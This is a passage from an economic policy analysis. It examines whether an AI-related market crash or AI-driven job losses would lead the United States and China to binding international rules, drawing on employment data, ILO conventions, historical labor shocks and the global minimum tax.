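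Investors already treat some Chinese advances as bad news for companies elsewhere. In January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Over the following weeks, investors bid up Chinese technology shares. In July 2026, South Korea's Kospi index fell 10% in a day after a report of a breakthrough in China's chip industry added to existing worries about AI, according to CNA's *Seoul, Tokyo lead Asian plunge as tech stocks suffer fresh rout* (2026). If China's progress helped to cause the next crash, Washington would be more likely to respond with export controls than with a treaty.

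The 2008 crisis also gives this view some support. Rush Doshi, a scholar of Chinese strategy who later worked in the Biden White House, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that Chinese leaders took the crisis as a sign of American decline and became more ambitious in Asia. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, had earlier questioned whether Chinese policy changed as much after 2008 as many Americans believed. Doshi's account is consistent with China's cooperation in the G20, because a government can help contain a panic and then try to take advantage of a weakened rival a year or two later. Negotiators might still be drafting a treaty by then.

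Falling share prices would also make limits on AI politically harder to announce. In September 2026, calls by AI executives for slower development lowered technology shares around the world. The Nasdaq lost only 0.6% that day, but Nvidia fell 3.4% and the chipmaker Micron 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. The fall on 5 November began with the prospect of limits on data centers. A president whose voters had just lost part of their retirement savings would hesitate to sign a treaty that might reduce those savings further.

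That objection applies mainly to limits on building AI. Rules that made banks test their trading programs or keep backup suppliers might reassure investors and raise share prices. The midterms also showed that some voters want limits whatever happens to Nvidia.

A slump could even increase trade in AI between the two countries. Nvidia would want Chinese customers to replace the American ones it had lost, and Trump agreed in December 2025 to let it sell a fairly advanced chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Such sales would give both countries a reason to avoid a complete break, but would not require common rules. The sales are also controversial. On 3 December 2026, in the middle of the sell-off, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about suspected diversion of its chips.

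The rivalry argument seems stronger for a collapse in AI valuations, because the harm would be uneven and the obvious remedy would be for each government to help its own companies. The case for cooperation is better after a cyberattack or a banking panic, because neither government could protect its own banks if the other country's payments stopped.

### How Washington and Beijing talk to each other

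US and Chinese officials have ways to reach each other in a financial emergency. The US Treasury and China's central bank set up a financial working group in 2023. In August 2024 they exchanged letters on financial stability, along with a list of officials to contact during market stress. Regulators from both countries also meet at the FSB and the Basel Committee. But the Federal Reserve still has no swap line with China's central bank.

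The two governments have had less contact over AI. Diplomats held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that provided for no inspections and did not cover finance. In 2025 the main channel became the trade talks, in which Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng negotiated over tariffs, rare minerals and chips.

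Trump and Xi were due to meet in the third week of November 2026, when China hosted a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. On 19 November investors were waiting for a three-way meeting with Russia's President Putin, according to RYT9. The tariff proposal came six days later. On 30 November three US government departments issued a joint warning about doing business in China, RYT9 reported. Evidently, a planned meeting between leaders does not necessarily stop either government from putting pressure on the other.

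A contact list is useful only if the people on it answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Central bankers usually have better relations with each other than generals do, but a cyberattack that each side blamed on the other would strain those relations too.

### What kind of crash would test the argument

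The dot-com crash is the closest precedent for a collapse in technology shares, but it does not test the argument, because China hardly suffered. The S&P 500 lost nearly half its value between 2000 and 2002, while China's economy grew by more than 8% in 2001. Congress tightened American accounting law in 2002, mainly because of frauds at Enron and WorldCom, but no one could have expected a worldwide treaty, which China would have had to sign.

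A proper test would need heavy losses in both countries within the same few months. As a rough guide, shares in both might fall by a third and stay low, and both central banks might have to make emergency loans to keep large banks open. Investigators would also need to show that AI systems, or attackers using them, had caused much of the damage. The events of November 2026 met none of these conditions. The 2008 crisis was large enough, though China suffered mainly through trade, and AI had no part in it.

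The claim that shared harm leads to binding rules would gain support if, within two or three years of the crash, the United States and China both accepted a legal duty they had refused before it. Even a modest duty to warn other countries of AI failures would count. If a crash of that size produced only another set of voluntary standards, that would seriously weaken the claim. If the losses fell almost entirely on Americans and no treaty followed, Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly say that their condition had not been met.

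The most revealing case would be one in which criminals with no link to either state used AI to break into payment software that both American and Chinese banks relied on. Both governments would suffer, neither would be to blame, and neither could expect to gain from the other's losses.

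## Whether AI job losses would arrive as a sudden shock

Job losses from AI may be spread over years, unlike a market crash. If employers stop replacing people who leave, a country could lose millions of jobs over a decade without an alarming drop in any single month. If they make the same cuts during a recession, the losses could come within a year. Governments would be much more likely to treat the sudden losses as a crisis, but American data for 2026 look more like the gradual case.

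### The same losses over one year or ten

About 163.6 million Americans had jobs in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). If AI eliminated 5% of those jobs (about 8.2 million) within a year, about 680,000 would disappear each month. Employers laid off or discharged about 1.6 million people in September, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), so monthly layoffs would rise by more than 40%. Spread over ten years, the same loss would be only about 68,000 jobs a month.

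That smaller loss is hard to see among the 5.4 million people employers hired in September and the 5.3 million who left their jobs. Official estimates are also too imprecise to reveal it quickly. In December the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, a correction nearly as large as a month of the slow loss.

The effect on unemployment also depends on how soon people find other work. The table shows how much AI would raise the unemployment rate by the end of each period if a fixed share of the workers it displaced found new jobs each month.

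| | One in four finds work each month | One in ten finds work each month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of jobs lost over one year | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 5% of jobs lost over ten years | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

If none of the workers who lost their jobs in the one-year case found new ones, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 8.8%. These figures exclude further job losses caused by those workers spending less.

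### What sets the pace

Workers have taken up AI quickly. Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, reports that the share of euro area employees using it rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Personal computers and the internet took about a decade to reach similar levels. But only 7% of euro area firms make significant use of AI. An employee may finish a report sooner with a chatbot, but the company may still need as many people, and it usually has to reorganize its work before it can cut staff.

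Job losses also come more slowly if AI takes over tasks instead of whole jobs. Suppose ten people answer customers' questions and AI takes over 30% of the work. The employer could manage with seven people if the number of questions stayed the same. If better service brought in 40% more questions, the employer would still need nearly all ten. If AI could do the entire job, the employer would need none of them.

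A 2024 IMF study that Lane cites estimated that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, and that AI might help workers in roughly half of those jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimated in 2025 that one in four workers worldwide had a job with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% of all workers were in the most exposed group. Both studies estimated how many jobs AI could affect, not how many would disappear.

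Employers can also shrink without dismissing anyone. About 2.1% of American workers quit in October. At that rate, a typical employer that didn't replace people who quit would lose more than a fifth of its staff in a year. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), and could in principle make much of that cut by not filling vacancies. But people are less willing to quit when other employers aren't hiring. If the monthly rate fell to 1%, the same typical employer would lose only about 11% of its staff in a year, and would have to lay people off if it needed to shrink faster. Hiring freezes at enough companies could therefore lead to a wave of layoffs.

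A recession could bunch the losses together. Firms often put off painful reorganizations while business is good. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that most of the loss of routine American jobs since the mid-1980s happened around recessions. If employers postponed three years of the slow loss and then made those cuts within six months, about 400,000 jobs a month would disappear, in addition to those lost to the recession itself.

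The American economy was not close to a recession in late 2026. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, partly because of investment in AI, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). A collapse of that investment could cause a recession, and companies short of money might then replace staff with the AI they already had. A crash in AI shares and job losses to AI could therefore happen together, even though they have opposite causes.

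### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the others, after adjustment for changes that affected whole firms.

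*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updated the study in August 2026. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mainly hired fewer young people, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do tasks for people instead of helping with them.

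The researchers do not say that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began to open before AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve had just begun to raise interest rates and over six months before ChatGPT came out. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Higher rates may have started the decline and AI may have prolonged it.

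Young workers have had similar job losses without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government records to compare the employment of workers aged 22 to 24 with that of older workers, both in industries exposed to AI and in others. On this relative measure, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% by the end of 2025. The same measure fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession. In those recessions, though, older workers in the same industries also lost jobs, which has not clearly happened this time. A second data source showed a decline of about 12%, but only 2% when the data were weighted differently.

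### Few signs in the national figures

The unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, but the number of people with jobs also fell slightly and the labor force shrank by about a million. Still, only about 1% of workers lost their jobs to layoffs or dismissals in October, close to a record low. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both fields that seem vulnerable to AI.

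Researchers disagree about whether unemployment has risen more among workers exposed to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford institute SIEPR, puts the rise since 2022 at 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports a larger rise in exposed occupations, especially among the young. Exposed workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster. Differences in how researchers measure exposure may explain part of the disagreement.

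*Aggregate or Structural?*, by Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), also found that workers exposed to AI were having more trouble finding jobs, but less exposed workers accounted for roughly half of the overall decline in job finding since mid-2023. Researchers at the Dallas Fed traced the fall in young people's employment mainly to fewer of them moving into exposed jobs from outside the workforce. Someone who leaves college, finds nothing suitable and stops looking does not count as unemployed, so the official unemployment rate could miss some of the damage.

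Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they included those who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had kept its pre-pandemic pace. They acknowledged that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree might explain part of the gap. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or roughly 17,000 a month, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

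The evidence from Europe looks similar. Lane found little evidence that AI had substantially affected euro area employment, although very large companies told the ECB that AI was one of the main reasons they expected to hire so little. According to SIEPR, a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employment records found changes in their tasks but not yet in their jobs, hours or pay.

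### Forecasts of rapid displacement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and he has also said it could push unemployment to 20%. In today's American labor force, that would mean about 27 million more unemployed people, a net increase of some 450,000 a month for five years. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that graduates in 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu's results give no sign that this happened.

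Many economists expect a slower change. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab described AI's effects as "very specific impacts in very targeted populations," according to Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025). Her group measured how quickly the American mix of occupations was changing and found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to TechRepublic's *Study*, the group noted that technology has usually disrupted workplaces "over decades, rather than months or years." An update in October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

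The historical argument is reasonable, but AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could shorten the delay. A company can start using a new model without buying machines, and the same model can do many kinds of office work. Most of the employment data end in 2025 or mid-2026 and mainly cover companies that were still experimenting with AI. The data are strong evidence that mass displacement has not already begun, but much weaker evidence of what employers will do with AI agents that can work for days without help.

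### Who decides that AI cost someone a job

The most widely quoted count of job cuts blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. In November 2026, employers announced 75,321 cuts and blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times the number they blamed on AI in October, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of all those announced.

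Those AI-related cuts average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of all layoffs. The count leaves out unannounced layoffs and people whom companies never hired. It also includes planned cuts that employers may take years to carry out or may drop.

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors may prefer a company that says it is automating to one that admits it hired too many people or is losing customers. SIEPR notes that some companies cut staff to free up money for AI investment, which is different from replacing them with AI. Employers may also hide AI's role to avoid public controversy. In 2025 New York State began asking companies that gave notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and in the first months none said yes.

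Workers' own reports suggest far more job losses. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 Americans in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Across the whole workforce, 3% would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 cuts Challenger had attributed to AI since 2023. But 3% of the sample is only about 38 people, and they might not know why their employer let them go. Three times as many respondents said AI had helped them win a promotion.

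Economists who study occupations' exposure to AI commonly score each one by the share of its tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time, then compare employment in high- and low-scoring occupations. This method doesn't rely on anyone's stated reason for job losses, but the score measures what AI could do, not whether a particular employer used it. To establish whether AI caused the losses, researchers would need records of when each firm adopted AI, whom it then hired, and which departing workers it replaced. Without such records, governments could agree that jobs were disappearing but disagree about whether AI was the cause.

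### From lost wages to unpaid debts

People who lose their jobs may stop paying their mortgages and credit cards, which leaves lenders with losses. They also spend less, so shops and restaurants lose sales and lay off staff. *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (2018), by Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, found that losing a job raised a homeowner's likelihood of default about as much as a 35% fall in home equity.

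The first round of defaults would probably be small. Take the bank from the Basel III example, with 800 in home loans, 600 in business loans and 70 in equity. Suppose 5% of its mortgage borrowers lose their jobs, a quarter of those stop paying, and the bank recovers 60% of what they owe by selling their homes. The bank would lose 4 of its 70 in equity.

Now suppose that unemployment stays high and many homeowners have to sell at once. Defaults reach 8% of home loans, and the bank recovers half of each, so it loses 32. Businesses that have lost customers default on 5% of their loans, and the bank again recovers half, losing another 15. Its equity falls to 23, about 2.4% of its risk-weighted assets and well below the 4.5% minimum. Most of the danger to the bank comes from falling house prices and failing businesses rather than from the first people to lose their jobs.

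White-collar job losses could hurt lenders and shops more than the same number of lower-paid job losses, because well-paid workers tend to have larger mortgages and spend more. But they also usually have more savings, which would give them time to look for work or sell their home before they fell behind on their mortgage.

Large banks seem able to absorb a severe shock of this kind. In the Federal Reserve's June 2025 stress test, all 22 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in a hypothetical recession with 10% unemployment and a 33% fall in house prices. Losing 5% of jobs in a year would leave unemployment below 10%, even if nobody found new work. But the test assumed that the economy would eventually recover, and AI might permanently reduce some people's earnings. The test also didn't cover most nonbank lenders.

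Money that a company saves on wages may go to shareholders, lower prices or new investment. If $100 moves from workers who would have spent $90 of it to shareholders who spend $30, spending falls by $60 unless companies invest the difference or the government makes up for it. Central banks could encourage spending by cutting interest rates, but that would be harder if prices were already rising quickly. American inflation was 3.8% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

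### When a government would call it an emergency

Officials would first need a clearly abnormal number. The economist Claudia Sahm devised a common warning sign of recession, which is triggered when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. If AI eliminated 5% of jobs in a year and one in four displaced workers found a job each month, this would trigger the warning in about the third month. The same losses spread over ten years would never trigger it by themselves. The indicator can also give a false alarm, as it did in 2024, when no recession followed.

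Modest national job losses could become an emergency if they were concentrated in one region or profession. Twenty thousand layoffs in a single city would close shops and lower house prices there, but the same number spread across the country would barely make the news. If several large companies blamed AI for mass layoffs in the same week, a president could hardly ignore them, even though employers' explanations are weak evidence that AI was the cause. Trouble at banks would probably bring the fastest response, because officials may have only a weekend to rescue a failing bank.

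Little of this was visible in late 2026. The U.S. unexpectedly lost jobs in November, but only 6,000, and economists still expected interest rates to rise, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). A ten-year hiring freeze that kept millions of young people out of office work might eventually do as much harm as a year of mass layoffs, but governments would not have to act in any particular month.

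## What past job losses did to international rules

Governments have mostly responded to mass unemployment with domestic measures: tariffs, benefits, wage subsidies and public spending. Internationally, they have usually agreed on goals that were not legally binding. Their most ambitious employment treaty, the Havana Charter of 1948, never took effect.

| Episode | Size of the loss | Main domestic responses | Main international responses |
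|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | American unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933 | Tariffs, public works, unemployment insurance | A little-used convention in 1934, then the Havana Charter |
| Chinese imports after 2000 | 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011 | Retraining, disability benefits and, much later, tariffs | No new worldwide rules |
| Recession of 2008 | 8.7 million American jobs in about two years | Government spending, longer unemployment benefits, wage subsidies | A non-binding Global Jobs Pact |
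| COVID-19 | 22 million American jobs in two months | Wage subsidies, larger benefits, loans to employers | Joint borrowing in the EU, a non-binding appeal elsewhere |

The United States lost about 14% of its jobs to COVID-19, far more suddenly than in the earlier example, in which AI eliminates 5% in a year. The pandemic led to a treaty on health but not one on work.

### Tariffs first, then the Havana Charter

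The United States adopted the Smoot-Hawley tariff in June 1930. Congress began work on it before the 1929 crash, mainly to help farmers, so unemployment was not its original cause. But as job losses grew, many other governments also limited imports. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War*, a study of trade between 99 countries, estimates that American exports to countries that retaliated fell by 28% to 33%. World trade shrank by about 66% between 1929 and 1934, according to the Office of the Historian's *Protectionism in the Interwar Period*, although falling prices explain much of the drop.

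Some countries restricted trade much more than others during the Great Depression. Those on the gold standard could not use monetary policy to fight the slump, so they had more need of tariffs to help their workers. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin concluded that fewer countries would have restricted trade so heavily if more had left the gold standard, according to NBER's *The Roots of Protectionism in the Great Depression* (2009).

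International duties came later and were weaker. In 1934 the ILO adopted a convention on support for the unemployed, but only 14 states ratified it. Fifty-three countries signed the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* in 1948. Its second chapter required each member to take action to achieve "full and productive employment" at home, though members could choose measures that suited their own institutions. A country whose trade surplus made it harder for others to sustain employment had to help correct the imbalance. If a fall in employment threatened to spread, the organization could call its members together to discuss a response.

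The United Nations' *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* never took effect. President Truman gave up seeking approval from Congress in December 1950, and other countries had been waiting for the United States. No state deposited a formal acceptance, according to the charter's treaty register entry. Even if the charter had taken effect, a government with high unemployment could have said that it had tried to reduce it.

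The tariff rules survived separately, in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 countries had negotiated in 1947. Governments were willing to limit the harm they did to one another's exporters, but not to be accountable to one another for unemployment at home. The UN Charter of 1945 commits nearly every country to promote full employment, but its wording is so general that no government has had to change its policy because of it.

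### Chinese imports after 2000

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that the United States lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to competition from China from 1999 to 2011. That is only about 14,000 to 17,000 a month, close to the recent decline in American white-collar employment. But the losses were concentrated in towns that made furniture, clothing and similar goods, and many of those towns had not recovered a decade later.

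The main federal program for these workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid for retraining and extended their income support, but it reached few of them. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that spending on disability and other benefits in the affected areas rose far more than spending on the program. To qualify, workers had to show that foreign trade had contributed to their layoffs. Under a similar program for AI, officials would have to determine whether AI had caused each applicant's job loss, which is harder to establish than a rise in imports. Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

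When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it accepted a binding rule that for 12 years let other members restrict a sudden rise in its exports if the rise harmed their producers. Governments did not have to use this power. President George W. Bush refused every request to use it, and President Obama used it once, against tires in 2009. Broad American tariffs on Chinese goods came only in 2018, long after most of the jobs had gone. Slow AI job losses could likewise have their largest effect on trade policy years later, after voters have stopped expecting the jobs to return.

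### The recession of 2008 and the pandemic

In response to the 2008 crisis, G20 leaders meeting in Pittsburgh in September 2009 set a deadline for new bank capital rules. They also promised to adopt "key elements" of the Global Jobs Pact, a list of employment policies that the ILO had agreed on in June, but they set no deadline for doing so and arranged no reviews of compliance.

The leaders had good reason to treat bank failures and job losses differently. If a German bank fails, lenders in France may lose money, so France has an interest in how Germany supervises it. When a German factory closes, Germany pays the unemployment benefits, and the main effect on France is lower exports to Germany. Germany can also prevent layoffs without French help, as it did in 2009 by paying part of the wages of about 1.5 million people on reduced hours.

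The EU went further during COVID-19. In May 2020, about two months after the first lockdowns, its members agreed to borrow jointly and lend the money to governments that were subsidizing wages. The scheme, called SURE, lent €98.4 billion to nineteen countries. It is the best evidence that sudden job losses can lead to binding international cooperation. But the EU already had a common budget, a court and a central institution that could borrow, and its members let the scheme expire at the end of 2022. The ILO's worldwide equivalent, a 2021 call to action, created no fund or legal duty.

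### How the ILO makes rules

The ILO, founded in 1919, has 187 member states. Each sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to an annual conference in Geneva. Each delegate votes individually, and adopting a convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. Governments must then put the convention before their legislature or another competent authority, but they don't have to ratify it. The United States has ratified only 14.

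More states tend to accept conventions that require less of them. The Employment Policy Convention of 1964 calls for an active policy to promote full employment, and 117 states had ratified it by May 2026. A 1988 convention sets standards for unemployment benefits, generally at least half of previous earnings. Only eight states had ratified it by February 2024, according to MDWiki's *Employment Promotion and Protection against Unemployment Convention, 1988*.

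States that ratify a convention must report on how they apply it, and other members can file complaints. If a government refuses to act on an inquiry's findings, the ILO can invoke Article 33 of its constitution and recommend further action. It has done so only three times, against Myanmar in 2000 and 2025 and Belarus in 2023, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). These cases concerned forced labor and the suppression of trade unions, and other countries could still ignore the recommendation. The ILO would be unlikely to use its strongest measure against a government for paying low unemployment benefits.

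### The 2026 convention on platform work

The ILO's members adopted their newest treaty without a crisis to prompt it. Convention No. 193, adopted on 12 June 2026, covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and online data labelers. Delegates approved it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Britain, Argentina and Chile were among the countries that abstained.

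The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires governments to make platforms tell workers when automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. A worker can ask for a written explanation of a decision that does serious harm, and for a review if the platform withholds pay or closes the worker's account. Platforms must involve people in this process where appropriate. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, considers such protections fairly new in international labor standards.

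The convention deals with how platforms treat workers, not how many people companies employ. It would help a driver whom an algorithm had wrongly dismissed, but not an accountant whose employer had replaced the whole department with AI.

The convention also does not bind anyone yet. It takes effect 12 months after two states have ratified it, and then only for states that ratify. In mid-September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. There were no reports of any ratification by early December. The United States voted against the convention, so it is unlikely to ratify. The conference also ran out of time to finish the non-binding recommendation meant to explain how to apply the convention.

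A state that does ratify a convention makes a stronger commitment than any in the Basel standards. It cannot give notice to leave until the convention has been in force for ten years, and leaving takes another year. These terms would keep a rule in place after memories of a crisis had faded, but only in countries that had chosen to accept it.

### Why taxing AI may need an agreement

A government can provide most help for displaced workers without other countries' consent. It might need their consent to fund that help by taxing AI companies' profits, if those companies can report the profits in other countries.

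Suppose an AI company makes a profit of 100, which it can report in country A or country B. A taxes profits at 25% to support displaced workers, while B taxes them at 10%. Moving the profit to B on paper costs the company 5. The company would pay 25 in A but only 15 in B, including the cost of moving the profit, so it reports the profit in B and A collects nothing.

A could keep the company by cutting its rate to 15%, but B might then cut its own to 5%, and A would have to go down to 10%. If B eventually charges nothing, A can collect no more than 5, a fifth of the money it planned to spend on its workers, although the company earns as much as before.

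Under a minimum tax of 15%, if B charges nothing, another country collects the 15. Moving then costs the company 20 in all, so A can charge up to 20%. B also has a reason to raise its rate to 15%, because otherwise the money goes to another country.

This is the best argument for international rules after a labor shock, but A could act without B's agreement by taxing what its own residents pay for AI services. A 5% tax on sales of 200 would raise 10 wherever the company reported its profit, though customers would probably bear some of the cost. The company's home government might still object. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

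### The 15% minimum tax and its American exemption

Governments agreed on a minimum tax in October 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Large multinational companies are supposed to pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. The agreement is not legally binding in itself. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* explains that countries apply it through their own legislation, although an EU directive makes it binding on EU members. Dozens of countries have adopted it, but China, India and the United States had not done so by the end of 2025.

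Three rules set the order in which countries can collect the missing tax. The country where the company earned the profit can collect the tax first. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can.

American companies are now exempt from the second and third rules. In 2025 Congress considered a "revenge tax" on investors from countries that applied such rules to American companies. The G7 promised an exemption that June, and Congress removed the tax from its bill. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the countries in its tax talks had accepted the exemption, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The terms apply from the start of 2026, though some countries still had to write them into law, as Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied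 Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026) reported. Governments are due to reassess them by 2029.

EY (2026) notes that American companies must still pay the first kind of top-up tax. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* lists Australia, Japan, Britain and many EU countries among those that have this tax. But the exemption gives other countries less reason to adopt it. In the example, B raised its rate because another country would otherwise collect the money. If no other country can, B may prefer to attract the company by charging nothing.

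The exemption does less harm than the example suggests, because the United States has its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits. If that tax took 13 from the company in the example, moving would cost it 18 in all, and A could still charge up to 18% without losing the company. But American law averages the tax a company pays across foreign countries, so a company that pays enough elsewhere can avoid the minimum tax on its profits in a tax haven. Congress can also change the law without other countries' consent.

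In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges still prefer the new terms to abandoning the tax. That is reasonable for the tax as a whole, but many of the largest AI companies are American, so a new international tax on AI profits would mainly affect the companies that Washington has just protected. Even the existing tax reserves no money for people who lose their jobs.

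### Proposals to support displaced workers

Most proposals for taxing AI or sharing its profits are national.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from use of their models | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2025 | Not law |
| A "robot tax" on large companies to help workers whom they replace | Senator Bernie Sanders, 2025 | Not law |
| An AI Horizon Fund, which AI companies would finance, for training and infrastructure | Senator Mark Kelly, 2025 | Not law |
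| A "windfall clause," by which AI companies promise to share extremely large profits | Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford, 2020 | No leading AI company is known to have signed one |
| A Global Fund for Social Protection, to help poor countries pay basic benefits | UN special rapporteur Olivier De Schutter, 2021 | Governments have not created it |

Some economists have also suggested taxing computing power. Data centers are harder to move abroad than profits on paper, but companies can build new ones there, so a high tax would cause the same problem more slowly. In 2017 the European Parliament called for rules on robots but rejected a proposal to tax robot owners to pay for retraining workers.

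The EU has a small shared fund for displaced workers, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which has helped pay for retraining since 2007 and now covers large layoffs caused by automation. When Dell moved production from Ireland to Poland in 2009, the fund provided €14.8 million for 2,400 Irish workers, about €6,200 each. In 2024 EU governments cut the fund's annual limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. At €6,200 per worker, the new limit would help about 5,000 people a year. A labor shock could persuade governments to raise the limit, but they have not prepared the fund for one.

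*Mitigating AI's Harmful Effects in Developing Economies through Contracting* (Steinberg, 2024) proposes a worldwide commission, perhaps as large as the World Health Organization, to write standard contracts between companies and developing countries. A company might promise not to automate certain work, possibly in return for a subsidy. Steinberg, then a law student, argues that companies could gain goodwill and keep future customers. But a company that keeps its workers bears the full cost, and most of what those workers spend goes to other companies. Few would sign without a large subsidy, and no government has taken up the idea.

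Steinberg is right, though, that the profits and the job losses may be in different countries. The Philippines has about 1.8 million people in call centers and other outsourced office work. If foreign companies replaced them with American AI systems, the Philippine government would have to support the workers but could tax little of the profit. An international fund would do the most good in such a case, but the countries that needed it would have little power to make the United States contribute.

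### Tariffs, limits on outsourcing and subsidies

Governments might instead try to keep the remaining jobs at home. In 2025 US Senator Bernie Moreno introduced a bill to tax payments for outsourced services at 25% and spend the money on training American workers. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice proposed a bill to withhold federal grants and loans from companies that move call centers abroad, and to require companies to tell callers when they are talking to AI. Neither bill has become law, but both show how easily concern about AI could lead to measures against foreign workers.

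Such measures would not address the main cause of the losses. A tariff can make an imported chair more expensive, but if an American insurer replaces its clerks with an American model, there is no import to tax. A tax on outsourcing might speed up automation, because it would make foreign workers more expensive than AI. Subsidies to employers could save jobs for a time, as they did during COVID-19, but a government cannot easily keep paying for work that AI does more cheaply.

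These measures could still be popular, and international law may restrain them less than it once did. In 2003 President Bush withdrew steel tariffs after the WTO ruled against them and the EU threatened to retaliate. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, because the United States has blocked appointments. A government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing.

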